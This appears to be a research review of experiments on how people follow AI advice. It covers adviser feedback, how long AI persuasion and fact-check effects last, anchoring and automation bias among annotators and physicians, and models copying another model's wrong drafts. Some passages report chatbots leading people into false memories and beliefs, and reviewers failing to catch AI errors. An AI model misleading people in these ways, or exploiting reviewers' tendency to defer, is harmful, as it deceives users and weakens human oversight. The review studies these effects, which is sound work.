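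The table shows how often the adviser persuaded people on the fifth question. In the first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, this was a question they had been unsure about. The third experiment had 420 students, including some who received only short hints. There, the fifth question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer.

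| Fifth question | Feedback on earlier answers? | Adviser had always been right | Adviser had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student was unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Student was unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Student was confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Student was confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

When people got no feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded them about as often as one that had been right four times (38% versus 48%, a difference that was not statistically significant). When feedback showed them the four errors, people followed the unreliable adviser much less, but those who had been unsure still followed it 61% of the time.

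Feedback can also make people more vulnerable to an adviser's later errors. In the third row, a previously reliable adviser talked 67% of people out of a correct answer that they had been about 95% sure of, compared with 38% without feedback. Learning that the adviser had been right four times gave people a good reason to trust it, and that trust misled them when it was wrong.

People could learn from feedback without the adviser's arguments. Some students in the third experiment saw only a one-line hint naming the supposed answer. With feedback, they followed a previously reliable source of hints 25% of the time and an unreliable one 6% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. Conversation made the adviser more persuasive overall, but people seem to have used its track record in much the same way as that of the hints.

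Even without feedback, people were somewhat sensitive to false claims. In the second experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them on the first four questions, the reliable adviser persuaded them 83% of the time and the unreliable one 53%. People often rejected a false answer when they were confident of their own, but doing so did not make them more cautious on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

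People may still follow an AI's advice after concluding that it is unreliable. Students who had received feedback on the always-wrong adviser rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, yet it persuaded 61% of them on the fifth question. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) describes this kind of failure more generally. Feedback may leave people's stated belief about an AI unchanged, change it too little, or change it without changing how much they rely on the AI. Asking users whether they trust a system could therefore make a correction look more successful than it was.

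The fourth experiment, with 386 participants, compared GPT-5 with human advisers, and everyone received feedback. Across all questions, the AI persuaded people 83% of the time and the humans 65%. On the last question, an AI that had always been right persuaded 90% of people, and one that had been right half the time persuaded 55%. The figures for human advisers were 51% and 45%, a statistically indistinguishable pair. People may rely more on an AI's record than on a human's when judging the next answer, as the results with swapped labels might suggest. But the human advisers often didn't know the subject and may have explained even correct answers badly, which would have made their record look less impressive.

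People outside a laboratory seldom get feedback this clear. They usually ask an AI about things they don't already know, and the consequences of financial or career advice may take years to appear. Even then, a bad result could have many causes. Jones and colleagues tested only prompt, authoritative feedback and no feedback, so it remains unclear how well people learn from partial and delayed feedback.

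### Why warnings may work better here

A general warning reduced later errors in the tissue task, but a warning about biased autocomplete did not measurably protect people's opinions. No experiment has directly compared the two situations, so any explanation of the difference is an inference.

The most likely reason is that people can check the tissue sample itself, while someone writing about the death penalty has nothing similar to check. The evenly split samples support this explanation, because they also have no right answer, and the warnings didn't detectably reduce the AI's influence on how people judged them. If so, a warning would help people reviewing an AI's answer only if they could also see the evidence behind it.

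The warnings in the tissue task also came before people could form a habit. In the second experiment, people who had read the warning followed the wrong advice less often from the start, so they had less practice at making the error. Timing can't be the whole explanation, though, since one of the autocomplete warnings also came first and still failed. In the third tissue experiment, people followed the AI almost equally often with and without the warning, but those who had read it still seemed to make fewer errors later. Perhaps the warning led them to examine the samples more carefully once the labels were gone.

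These experiments tested only warnings given in advance. In the tissue experiments, Vicente and Matute did not test whether they could correct the habit after the AI was off, either by telling people which mix of cells it had misclassified or by letting them practice on a few such samples with feedback.

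## Follow-up studies of how long the belief and the correction last

Most of the experiments so far measured people's beliefs within minutes of a correction. Over the following weeks, the effects of both the AI system's original claim and the correction may fade. If the correction's effect fades faster, someone who seemed to have given up the false belief could move back toward it. What a person later believes therefore depends on the *retention* of both effects, which is the share of each immediate change that researchers can still measure later.

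### How long AI persuasion lasts

The largest follow-ups of AI persuasion concern political opinions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had British adults discuss political issues with chatbots that tried to persuade them. Their first experiment had 29,560 participants, and they surveyed people again a month later. Among those who had talked to GPT-4o and answered both surveys, 36% of the immediate change in opinion from a first conversation remained, as did 42% of the change from a second. Everyone had been debriefed at the end of the original session, so part of the change outlasted the debrief, but the researchers did not test the debrief's effect.

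Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed participants for longer in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They compared six AI models with human persuaders, including professional canvassers and champion debaters, on ten British policy questions. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. In September 2026, 2,782 of the roughly 4,000 participants rated the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations (median ten months). The table shows the effects in points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

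| Persuader | Effect right after the conversation | Effect at follow-up | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 14% |
| Human | 7.3 | 0.4 | 5% |

The remaining AI effect was small but statistically detectable, with a 95% range of 0.4 to 3.3 points, while the human effect was not detectable. People who had talked to an AI were as likely to return for the follow-up as those who had talked to a human, but the researchers had not preregistered it. In a separate experiment, AI persuaded people to give much more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. When the researchers gave them another £1 about four and a half months later, the earlier conversation had no detectable effect on how much they donated.

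The two studies used different models and issues, so their results don't form a single curve. But if an effect kept only 40% of its size each month, about 1% would remain after five months and almost nothing after ten. The 14% in the later study suggests that AI persuasion fades quickly at first and then more slowly.

These persuaders mixed true and false claims, and nobody tried to correct the resulting opinions. The figures are therefore only a rough guide to how long people would keep a plainly false belief.

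### Changes that lasted a week or two

Some smaller studies found no fading, though over shorter periods. An early experiment, *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery. Some then answered 25 questions from a chatbot, five of them misleading. One question mentioned the place where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot. When people agreed with a false detail, the chatbot told them they were right and elaborated on it.

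The chatbot group had an average of 1.82 false memories out of a possible five right afterwards and 1.84 a week later. In a control group that never saw the misleading questions, the average rose from 0.54 to 1.02 over the week. The effect therefore looks fully retained when the chatbot group is compared with itself a week earlier, but only partly retained when it is compared with the control group, because the gap between the groups shrank by about a third, from 1.28 to 0.82.

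A similar problem affects a small study of moral judgments, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). Fifty-three people in Hong Kong rated how immoral they found acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performed poorly. A chatbot then argued for a more lenient view of acts a participant had rated above the midpoint of a nine-point scale, and for a stricter view of those rated below it. Participants also discussed other acts with a chatbot that avoided moral questions. Forty-seven of them rated the acts again 14 to 16 days later.

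For the acts on which the chatbot urged leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 right after the conversation and to 6.81 at the follow-up. Ratings of the control acts also drifted down, and after subtracting that drift, the chatbot's effect was 0.47 points both times. Teng and colleagues describe the effects as growing stronger over the two weeks, but the difference between the last two ratings was not statistically significant.

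Another weakness of the design is that the chatbot always pushed ratings toward the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people rate the same thing again. The control acts started near the midpoint on average, so they would not show much of this movement. Teng and colleagues report additional analyses that they say rule it out as an explanation for their results.

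Two other studies found changes that lasted two weeks. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), people talked to a chatbot that favored either following moral rules or producing the best overall outcome. Among the 60 people who talked to the rule-based chatbot, the shift partly faded but remained above baseline. Among the 64 who talked to the outcome-based one, it did not fade significantly. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) tested a conversation designed to make people more aware of the limits of their knowledge. It reports that, among 400 participants, the effect after 14 days was 102% of its original size, with an uncertainty range from about 50% to 150%.

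The difference from the political studies may reflect the shorter wait, but the subject could also matter. People who change their minds about a government policy will probably hear the other side again in the news, but few will hear anyone argue about an imaginary manager's relative. If the subject does matter, a false belief from an AI system might last longest when it concerns something nobody else brings up.

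### How long fact-checks last

The effects of corrections also fade, sometimes within days. Chae, Groeling and Song (2026), in *Time is the fire in which message effects burn*, ran two experiments with a total of 6,983 participants. In the first, Americans read real claims about politicians that the fact-checker PolitiFact had checked, and rated them immediately and again two weeks later. The fact-checks changed beliefs at first, but most of the effect had disappeared by the second survey. The researchers found no lasting belief echoes, the leftover attitudes that Thorson had found immediately after corrections.

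In the second experiment, people rated a misleading claim about each candidate in the 2024 presidential race. One was that Harris wanted to defund the police, and the other was that Trump intended to cut Medicare. The researchers varied how long people waited before rating the claims again. The effect weakened after about five to seven days, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Extend the power of a fact-check with accuracy prompts*.

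Some participants also received "accuracy reminders", which asked them to keep thinking about whether the claims were accurate but did not repeat the full fact-check. These participants were more likely to hold on to the correction for up to two weeks. Yonsei CommSSK's *Longitudinal dynamics of fact-checking and misinformation correction* (2026), a summary from a research group involved in the study, explains that people may still know the truth but not have it in mind when they need it. A reminder could then bring it back, but only for someone who had already received a correction.

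*Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation* (Coppock, Gross and colleagues, 2023) came closer to the situation of someone misled by an AI. The researchers tested widely shared false claims during the 2020 US election, with 17,629 participants across eight experiments. For each claim, some people saw nothing, some saw the misinformation, and some saw the misinformation followed by PolitiFact's fact-check. The misinformation raised false belief by 4.3 points on a 100-point scale. The fact-check then lowered it by 10.5, leaving people about 6 points below those who had seen neither.

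The researchers surveyed participants again at least a week later, and in two of the experiments a third time. The article originally reported that 66% of the correction effect remained after one week and 50% after more than two weeks. Some of these figures came from an earlier version of the analysis, and the two-week result also relied on a coding error. *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* corrects the figures to 48.9% and 34.3%, and the second is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Only one of the six claims in the longer experiments still had a detectable correction effect at the end, and that effect had barely faded. An average retention of a third can therefore result from a single lasting correction among several that fade.

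These percentages measure the combined effect of the misinformation and the fact-check, so they don't show how quickly each one faded. After a week, people who had been misled and then corrected still believed the claims less than the control group did. After more than two weeks, the best estimate was still 4.4 points below the control group, but the 95% range ran from 11.6 points below to 2.8 points above. There was no clear sign that people had returned to the false belief, though a small rebound remains possible.

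Coppock and colleagues also review earlier studies, which had mixed results. Porter and Wood found that in three countries, 40% of the effect of fact-checks remained after two weeks, and a study of COVID-19 corrections in ten countries found that 39% remained. But Carey and colleagues found that COVID-19 corrections had no lasting effect in the United States or Britain.

The gap between corrected and uncorrected people can shrink because corrected people return to the false belief or because some uncorrected people learn the truth in the meantime. In the second case, retention of the correction would look lower than it is.

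### Whether corrections from chatbots last longer

A conversation with a chatbot may correct a belief more durably than a written fact-check. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had people describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with a chatbot that responded to their particular reasons for believing it. Their belief fell by about a fifth, and the reduction had not measurably faded two months later. However, these people had not learned the theory from an AI system.

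*Just the Facts* (2026), a replication that varied parts of the method, raises a question about the size of the original effect because participants had explained their evidence for the theory before they first rated their belief in it. Explaining a belief can expose gaps in a person's understanding, so the measured change may depend on whether the first rating comes before or after the explanation. This matters more for the size of the initial reduction than for whether it lasted.

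*AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) compared an AI tutor with a textbook passage as ways of correcting common misconceptions. The tutor worked better at first, but its effect faded more, so the gap between the two methods was smaller after two months. Both groups still held fewer misconceptions than a control group. The tutor's effect may have faded more because its explanations felt easy to follow but didn't change how people understood the subject, or because a larger effect had more room to shrink.

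Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested whether chatbots could reduce belief in new conspiracy theories, when there was little evidence to rebut them. One experiment began days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, with 472 people who held a conspiracy belief about it. The other followed the assassination of activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, with 1,042 such people. In both, discussing the theory with a chatbot reduced belief by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a conversation about cats and dogs.

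In the follow-ups one to two months later, the researchers asked about other events and theories instead of the original ones, to find out whether the conversation had made people more skeptical in general. After the Trump experiment, 270 of the original believers answered questions about a second assassination attempt. Those who had talked to the debunking chatbot had roughly half the odds of thinking that the truth about it would stay hidden.

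The Kirk follow-up was larger, with 872 returning believers, but its results were weaker. The earlier conversation had no detectable effect on conspiracy beliefs about a church shooting that happened after it. It reduced belief in other popular conspiracy theories by 3.3 points, but the reduction fell to 2.3 points and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers adjusted for who had returned. In a separate analysis, an estimated 12% of people's initial change of belief about Kirk carried over to the church shooting and 19% to the other theories. These figures measure how far skepticism spread to new subjects, so people could have kept much more of the original correction.

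Correcting people's mistakes may not help them avoid new ones. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues had people judge whether news headlines and images were real, discuss them with GPT-4o, and then judge new items alone. They recruited 105 people for three sessions over four weeks, but 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded 10 for failing attention checks, leaving 67.

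People were about 21 percentage points more accurate with the AI's help. But their accuracy on new items after each conversation was 15.3 points lower in the fourth week than in the first session. Nearly all the decline was in spotting fake items. Their accuracy before each conversation fell by a smaller amount that could be due to chance, so some of the decline after the conversations may reflect tiredness or short-term dependence on the AI. Everyone in the study used the AI, so the study can't show how people would have done over the same month without it.

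The later sessions also included two items that participants had already discussed with the AI. Answers to those items could have shown whether specific corrections lasted, but the researchers left them out of the analysis because they were studying how well people judged new items.

### When the belief outlasts the correction

A simple calculation shows how the two rates of fading interact. It assumes that the false claim and the correction fade separately:

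*net change = (shift from the false claim × its retention) − (shift from the correction × its retention)*

In the invented example from the first section, an AI system's false claim raised belief by 14 points and a correction lowered it by 19, leaving people 5 points below baseline. If 40% of the first shift remains some weeks later, the claim still raises belief by 5.6 points. People then end up 1.8 points above baseline if 20% of the correction remains (3.8 points), but 9.6 points below it if 80% remains (15.2 points). These percentages are illustrative, and no experiment has measured how much of each shift lasts for the same belief.

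In the same example, correct information lowered the corrected-only group's belief by 12 points. If this effect fades at the same rate as the correction in the misled group, the calculation also gives the residual influence.

| Change from baseline, in points | Right after the correction | Later, 20% of the correction retained | Later, 80% of the correction retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misled, then corrected | −5 | +1.8 | −9.6 |
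| Given only the correct information | −12 | −2.4 | −9.6 |
| Residual influence | 7 | 4.2 | 0 |

In the middle column, people again believe the claim more than they did at the start, mainly because they have lost most of the benefit of the correct information. The AI system's remaining influence is smaller than it was right after the correction, but a study that measured only how far belief was from its starting level would make that influence appear to have grown.

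The calculation also shows how much faster a correction's effect can fade than the false claim's before people end up above baseline. If the false claim moves people 14 points and the correction moves them back 19, the share of the correction's effect that remains must be at least 74% of the share that remains of the false claim's. For example, if 40% of the false claim's effect remains, at least 29.5% of the correction's must remain. The threshold would be about 77% and 82% in the two main studies by Costello and colleagues, where the correction more than reversed the chatbot's immediate effect. It would be only 41% in the election experiments, because the fact-checks moved people more than twice as far as the misinformation had. The lack of a clear rebound in the election experiments is therefore only weak reassurance about persuasive chatbots, where a correction can fade less before people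 end up above baseline.

The effects of the original argument and the correction may not fade separately. If someone learns from a correction that a piece of evidence is worthless, the original argument may no longer persuade them, even after they forget the correction. But if people remember the argument and the correction as two separate things, the effect of one can outlast the other.

In what psychologists call the *sleeper effect*, people discount a message at first because they have a reason to distrust its source, then become more persuaded by it over time. A leading explanation is that they forget the reason for distrust faster than the message. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, pooled the research and found that persuasion grew over time when both the arguments and the reason for distrust had a strong initial impact. Persuasion grew more among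 people who were more able or motivated to think about the message, and when people learned of the reason for distrust after the message.

Someone who has a long, engaging conversation with a chatbot and then reads that the chatbot was unreliable meets several of these conditions. The sleeper effect is therefore a particular concern for disclosures made after a conversation, even if they seem to work well in the first few minutes. Correcting the content may be less vulnerable because it answers the argument itself, but evidence on fact-checks shows that the effect of a correction can fade too.

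### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have used an AI system to give people a false belief, corrected it, and measured how much of the belief remained weeks later. Costello and colleagues used an AI system to create false beliefs and then corrected them, but took the final rating right after the correction. The studies that followed AI persuasion over several months did not test corrections, and the follow-up studies of corrections tested beliefs that came from sources other than AI.

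The gap exists partly for ethical reasons. To measure how fast a false belief fades by itself, researchers would have to leave some people misled for weeks. Coppock and colleagues could not be sure that everyone would return for a later survey, so they showed the fact-checks to all the misled participants before the first session ended.

To avoid leaving anyone misled, researchers could correct the misled group in the first session, then, over several months, resurvey that group and another that received only the correction. Comparing the two groups would show how much of the earlier system's influence remained after the correction, but it would not separately measure how well people retained the false claim.

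## Experiments on human reviewers who see the AI system's answer first

In the studies so far, someone else corrected the person whom the AI system had misled. Many organizations expect a human reviewer to check an AI system's output and correct it before anyone acts on it. But reviewers often read the AI's answer before forming their own. A first answer tends to pull later judgments toward it (*anchoring*), and people tend to accept a machine's recommendation despite contrary information (*automation bias*). Either tendency could lead reviewers to approve the errors they are supposed to catch.

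### Labels that move toward the model's

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran a preregistered experiment in which 410 people made more than 7,000 annotations. The main part used 200 excerpts from conversations about COVID-19 in New York City. Participants chose which of 20 labels applied to each excerpt, such as "Getting back to normal" as a reason for vaccination. Five people labeled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some participants worked alone. Others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, shown as plain text, text marked as coming from AI, or labels already highlighted on the screen.

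Among people working without GPT-4's suggestions, the majority's choice matched 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had suggested. The match rose to between 81% and 87% among people who saw the suggestions, depending on how the labels appeared. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI therefore did little to reduce their influence.

The suggestions didn't save time. People spent an average of 54 seconds on each excerpt without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although seeing suggestions also meant rating them. People who saw suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they did no better on test questions with clear answers.

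Researchers often test a model by comparing its labels with human ones. Anchoring can make such a test circular, because the model's labels influence the human labels used to judge them. Suppose a model gives 20 excerpts a certain label, and reviewers working alone agree on 8 of them, so the model scores 40%. If the reviewers see the model's labels first and accept 16, the same labels score 80%.

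In the experiment, GPT-4's average score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when Schroeder and colleagues scored it against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The score, called F1, runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both wrong and missed labels. The score for Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. The suggestions also changed what the conversations seemed to show. People working alone applied the label for basing a vaccine decision on data to 4 excerpts, while people who saw GPT-4's suggestions applied it to 19.

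Some of the new labels may have been improvements. The task was subjective, people working alone often disagreed, and a suggestion could draw attention to something they had missed. The experiment had no independent set of right answers to check the labels against. Experts might have resisted the suggestions more than these paid online workers did.

### Checking an answer that is usually right

Questions with known answers can show whether reviewers catch errors. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) used such questions in two studies of *scalable oversight*, the problem of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The questions covered law, medicine and Lojban (an invented language), and each had two possible answers. Participants knew that the AI was usually, but not always, right, and its accuracy was 75%.

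In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, then asked a chatbot about them and could revise their answers. Half also read AI-written arguments for both possible answers before the conversation. Accuracy rose from 55% before any contact with the AI to 71% afterwards, but people would have scored 75% by always accepting the AI's answer.

People who read both arguments scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, a difference too small to show an overall benefit. They did better on the questions the AI got wrong, but the researchers had not planned that analysis. Their confidence also predicted their accuracy less well, partly because they were less sure of an AI that was usually correct.

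The second study gave reviewers much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom answered 48 questions each. For each one, they gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Final accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions on the list were likely to help.

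After doing their own research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that finding support for any of its claims made people trust its conclusion. For example, someone who confirms that GPT-4 translated most of a Lojban sentence correctly may become more confident in its final choice, even if it mistranslated the one word that determines the right answer.

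Everyone in both studies judged the question before seeing the AI's answer, so neither study can show whether judging first helps. Judging first clearly didn't make people independent of the AI, but in the first study their initial answers were little better than guesses, so they had little reason to stick with them.

In the second study, ten other people did the research without any AI and scored 73%, compared with 75% for the AI. Comparing independent answers can show where errors are likely. If the AI and these researchers made mistakes independently, they would disagree on about 39% of the questions, and those questions would include 73% of the AI's errors. When they agreed, they would be wrong only 11% of the time. In practice, some questions would be hard for both, so disagreement would reveal fewer errors. It would reveal even fewer if a reviewer had drifted toward the AI's answer.

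### Physicians who received wrong advice

Professional training might protect reviewers better. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

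Graders who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% range 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians named the correct diagnosis as their first choice in 90.5% of cases with the error-free set and 76.1% with the flawed one. If the flawed set did no harm in the three cases where its recommendations were correct, scores fell by an average of about 28 points in the three cases where they were wrong. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

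The trial had no group without AI, so part of the difference could come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that had a baseline. Correct AI support greatly increased the chance of an accurate decision, while incorrect support lowered accuracy significantly below the baseline.

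Experience only partly protects reviewers from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Real systems may have quite different error rates. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced readers were correct 80% of the time and the most experienced 82%. When it was wrong, they were correct 20% and 46% of the time. In another simulation, reported in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents chose the right next step for 84% of breast-imaging cases with correct AI estimates and 67% with wrong ones. Diagnostic accuracy fell mainly among residents early in their training.

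Physicians may rely on AI less in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial that compared physicians' notes from real consultations with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, so there was no sign that physicians were copying the chatbot's assessments. But the comparison doesn't show what physicians would have done if the chatbot had been wrong.

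Physicians also ignore good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians scored 76% with access to a language model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it. Making reviewers trust all AI advice less could therefore prevent some errors and cause others.

### When several AI systems give advice

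A second AI opinion might help a reviewer decide when to trust the first. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested panels of one, three or five AIs with crowdworkers in Japan. Of the 348 participants, 260 took part in the comparison of panel sizes. Each made 50 predictions of one kind: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. For each prediction, they gave an initial answer, read each AI's advice in turn, and then gave a final answer. The AIs were simple statistical models, each 70% accurate, with explanations written by GPT-4o.

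People were right 64% of the time before seeing any advice. On the income task, final accuracy was 70.6% with one AI and 73.7% with three. Three AIs also raised median accuracy on the dating task from 64% to 68%, but made no reliable difference to predictions of reoffending. Five AIs were not reliably better than one on any task.

The table shows what happened with three AIs when a person's first answer differed from the majority's.

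| Task | Kept a correct answer when all three AIs were wrong | Kept a correct answer when two of the three were wrong | Switched to the correct answer when all three AIs were right | Switched to the correct answer when two of the three were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

A dissenting AI helped people keep correct answers but made them less likely to accept correct advice. Unanimous advice had the opposite effects. With only one AI, people kept 49%, 73% and 56% of their correct answers on the three tasks, more than they did against three AIs that agreed on the wrong answer.

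In panels of five, advice improved accuracy when four AIs agreed and one dissented, but not when they split three to two. Some people may have treated the majority as useful evidence while others felt pressure to conform, and participants' comments mention both. Giving the AIs human faces, names and a conversational tone had no detectable effect on accuracy.

Tsuchiya and Baba didn't test panels of two, but their results suggest that a second AI that agrees with the first makes reviewers more willing to accept an answer. Whether that added willingness is justified depends on how independent the two systems are. Suppose each is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, they agree 58% of the time, and a shared answer is right about 84% of the time. If the second repeats the first, they always agree, and the shared answer is right only 70% of the time. A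 reviewer who sees one pair of matching answers can't tell which case applies.

Different models can have similar tendencies even if neither sees the other's output. In the annotation experiment, GPT-4's and Llama's labels agreed more with each other (0.62) than either model's labels did with those of people working alone.

A second opinion can also be a warning about a particular answer. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, again with deliberate errors in three. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a traffic-light color. The rating was the average from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than physicians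 who saw only the recommendations (95% range 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial tested the general accuracy figure and the case ratings together, so either could have produced the gain. The case ratings seem the more likely cause, because they could point physicians to the flawed recommendations. But researchers had inserted those errors, and other models had no particular reason to share them. Other models might miss more of the mistakes that a language model makes on its own.

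### Judging before seeing the answer

The simplest remedy for anchoring is to hide the AI's answer until reviewers have recorded their own, but the evidence for it is mixed. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a 2026 study by Orson Xu and colleagues in which nearly 800 laypeople and medical professionals used an AI tool to diagnose skin conditions. People deferred to the AI more when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. Even physicians did this, especially when the recommendation came with an explanation written by a language model.

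Reviewers who defer less to an AI system don't always make better decisions. In Everett, Bunning and colleagues' *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), 70 US physicians diagnosed written cases with a customized version of GPT-4. Physicians who gave their own answers first scored 75% before they saw the AI's analysis and 82% afterward. Those who saw the analysis first scored 85%, but the difference between 82% and 85% could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher (95% range 1.1 to 16).

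This result makes sense if the AI is usually right. It scored 87% by itself, and the researchers planted no errors, so deferring to it would usually have helped. Judging first should help more when the AI is less accurate or when a rare error would do serious harm. Among physicians who judged first, seeing the AI's analysis raised the score for diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

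The AI can also anchor on the human's answer. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues checked whether the AI's list of possible diagnoses included all three of the physician's initial suggestions. It did in 48% of cases when the AI had seen those suggestions first, despite instructions to disregard them, and in 3% when it had not seen them. The two opinions are therefore independent only if the physician and the AI each answer before seeing the other's work.

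### Changing what the reviewer sees

Another option is to show the AI's answer without its reasons. In the skin-condition study, AI advice with a language model's explanation improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. If these are percentage points, such advice helps on average only when the AI is right more than about 62% of the time. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when wrong advice came with a convincing explanation. According to Columbia DBMI, Xu thinks that experts can check an explanation against what they know, while other people may treat the explanation itself as part of the evidence.

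Hiding the AI's reasons might therefore protect laypeople from bad advice. Students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues similarly resisted one-line hints better than conversations. But laypeople would probably also accept good advice less often, and all reviewers would lose a way to find mistakes. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, some people questioned the chatbot, noticed that it contradicted itself, and so reached the right answer despite its initial error.

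None of these experiments directly tests the alternative of showing reviewers evidence without a verdict. The first oversight study comes closest. It gave participants arguments for both sides, which helped when the AI was wrong, but they could still ask the chatbot which answer it preferred. The suggested research questions in the second study didn't help, and among the first 67 participants, those who received them did slightly worse. Everyone in that study had already seen GPT-4's verdict, so we can't infer much from its results about evidence presented without one.

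People could also decide what counts as a good answer before an AI judges any. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) presents a prototype for evaluating AI-written reports this way. An expert reads reports in random order, without knowing which system wrote each one, and highlights important passages or makes notes. The expert marks each point as something a good report must include, should include or should avoid. A language model then turns the notes into consistent questions and checks every report against them. The expert can inspect the matches and change the wording.

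This would make the circularity in the annotation experiment less likely, because the model can't add criteria of its own. It also means that a useful point the expert misses stays out of the evaluation, even if the model could have suggested it. Dietz reports no experiment on whether people who use the prototype make better judgments.

### The AI Act's oversight requirement

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) explain in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the EU's AI Act treats human oversight as a main safeguard. The Act requires overseers to be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's outputs, disregard or reverse them, and stay alert to automation bias and over-reliance.

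These requirements cover high-risk AI systems and don't apply yet. Amendments the EU adopted in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027, for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law.

Training alone may not be enough to keep reviewers alert, since the physicians in Pakistan had learned to evaluate AI output critically and still did worse with flawed advice. The volume of work also makes it hard to stay alert. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must repeatedly authorize an AI agent's actions stop paying close attention to what they approve.

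## Tests of chains in which one language model reads another's output

A second AI system can correct a false claim that someone got from a first only if it has not adopted that claim too. If it has, the person hears the claim twice, apparently from two sources, and people tend to trust AI systems that agree with each other. The claim can reach the second system directly, when software passes text from one model to another, or through the user, who repeats it in a question.

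### When a wrong message replaces a right answer

Gong and colleagues found that after reading another model's draft answer, models got wrong 11% of the questions they could have solved from their own evidence. The researchers counted a question as solvable if the model answered it correctly at least twice in three tries without the draft. Across five sets of test questions and five receiving models, the rate reached 32% in the worst of the 25 combinations. In nearly all the cases the researchers audited, the model had copied the draft's specific wrong answer.

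The 11% understates the danger of a wrong draft, because it also covers questions on which the draft was right. In one combination, GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, wrote faulty drafts for 92 database tasks. A second copy could solve 17 of these tasks on its own, but got 11 of those 17 wrong after reading the draft. The faulty drafts did not help on any task.

A further test confirms that the receiving models follow the message's conclusion. The researchers reversed the messages' conclusions but kept their format and their references to the evidence. In all 11 combinations they tried, accuracy fell when a right conclusion became wrong and recovered when a wrong one became right.

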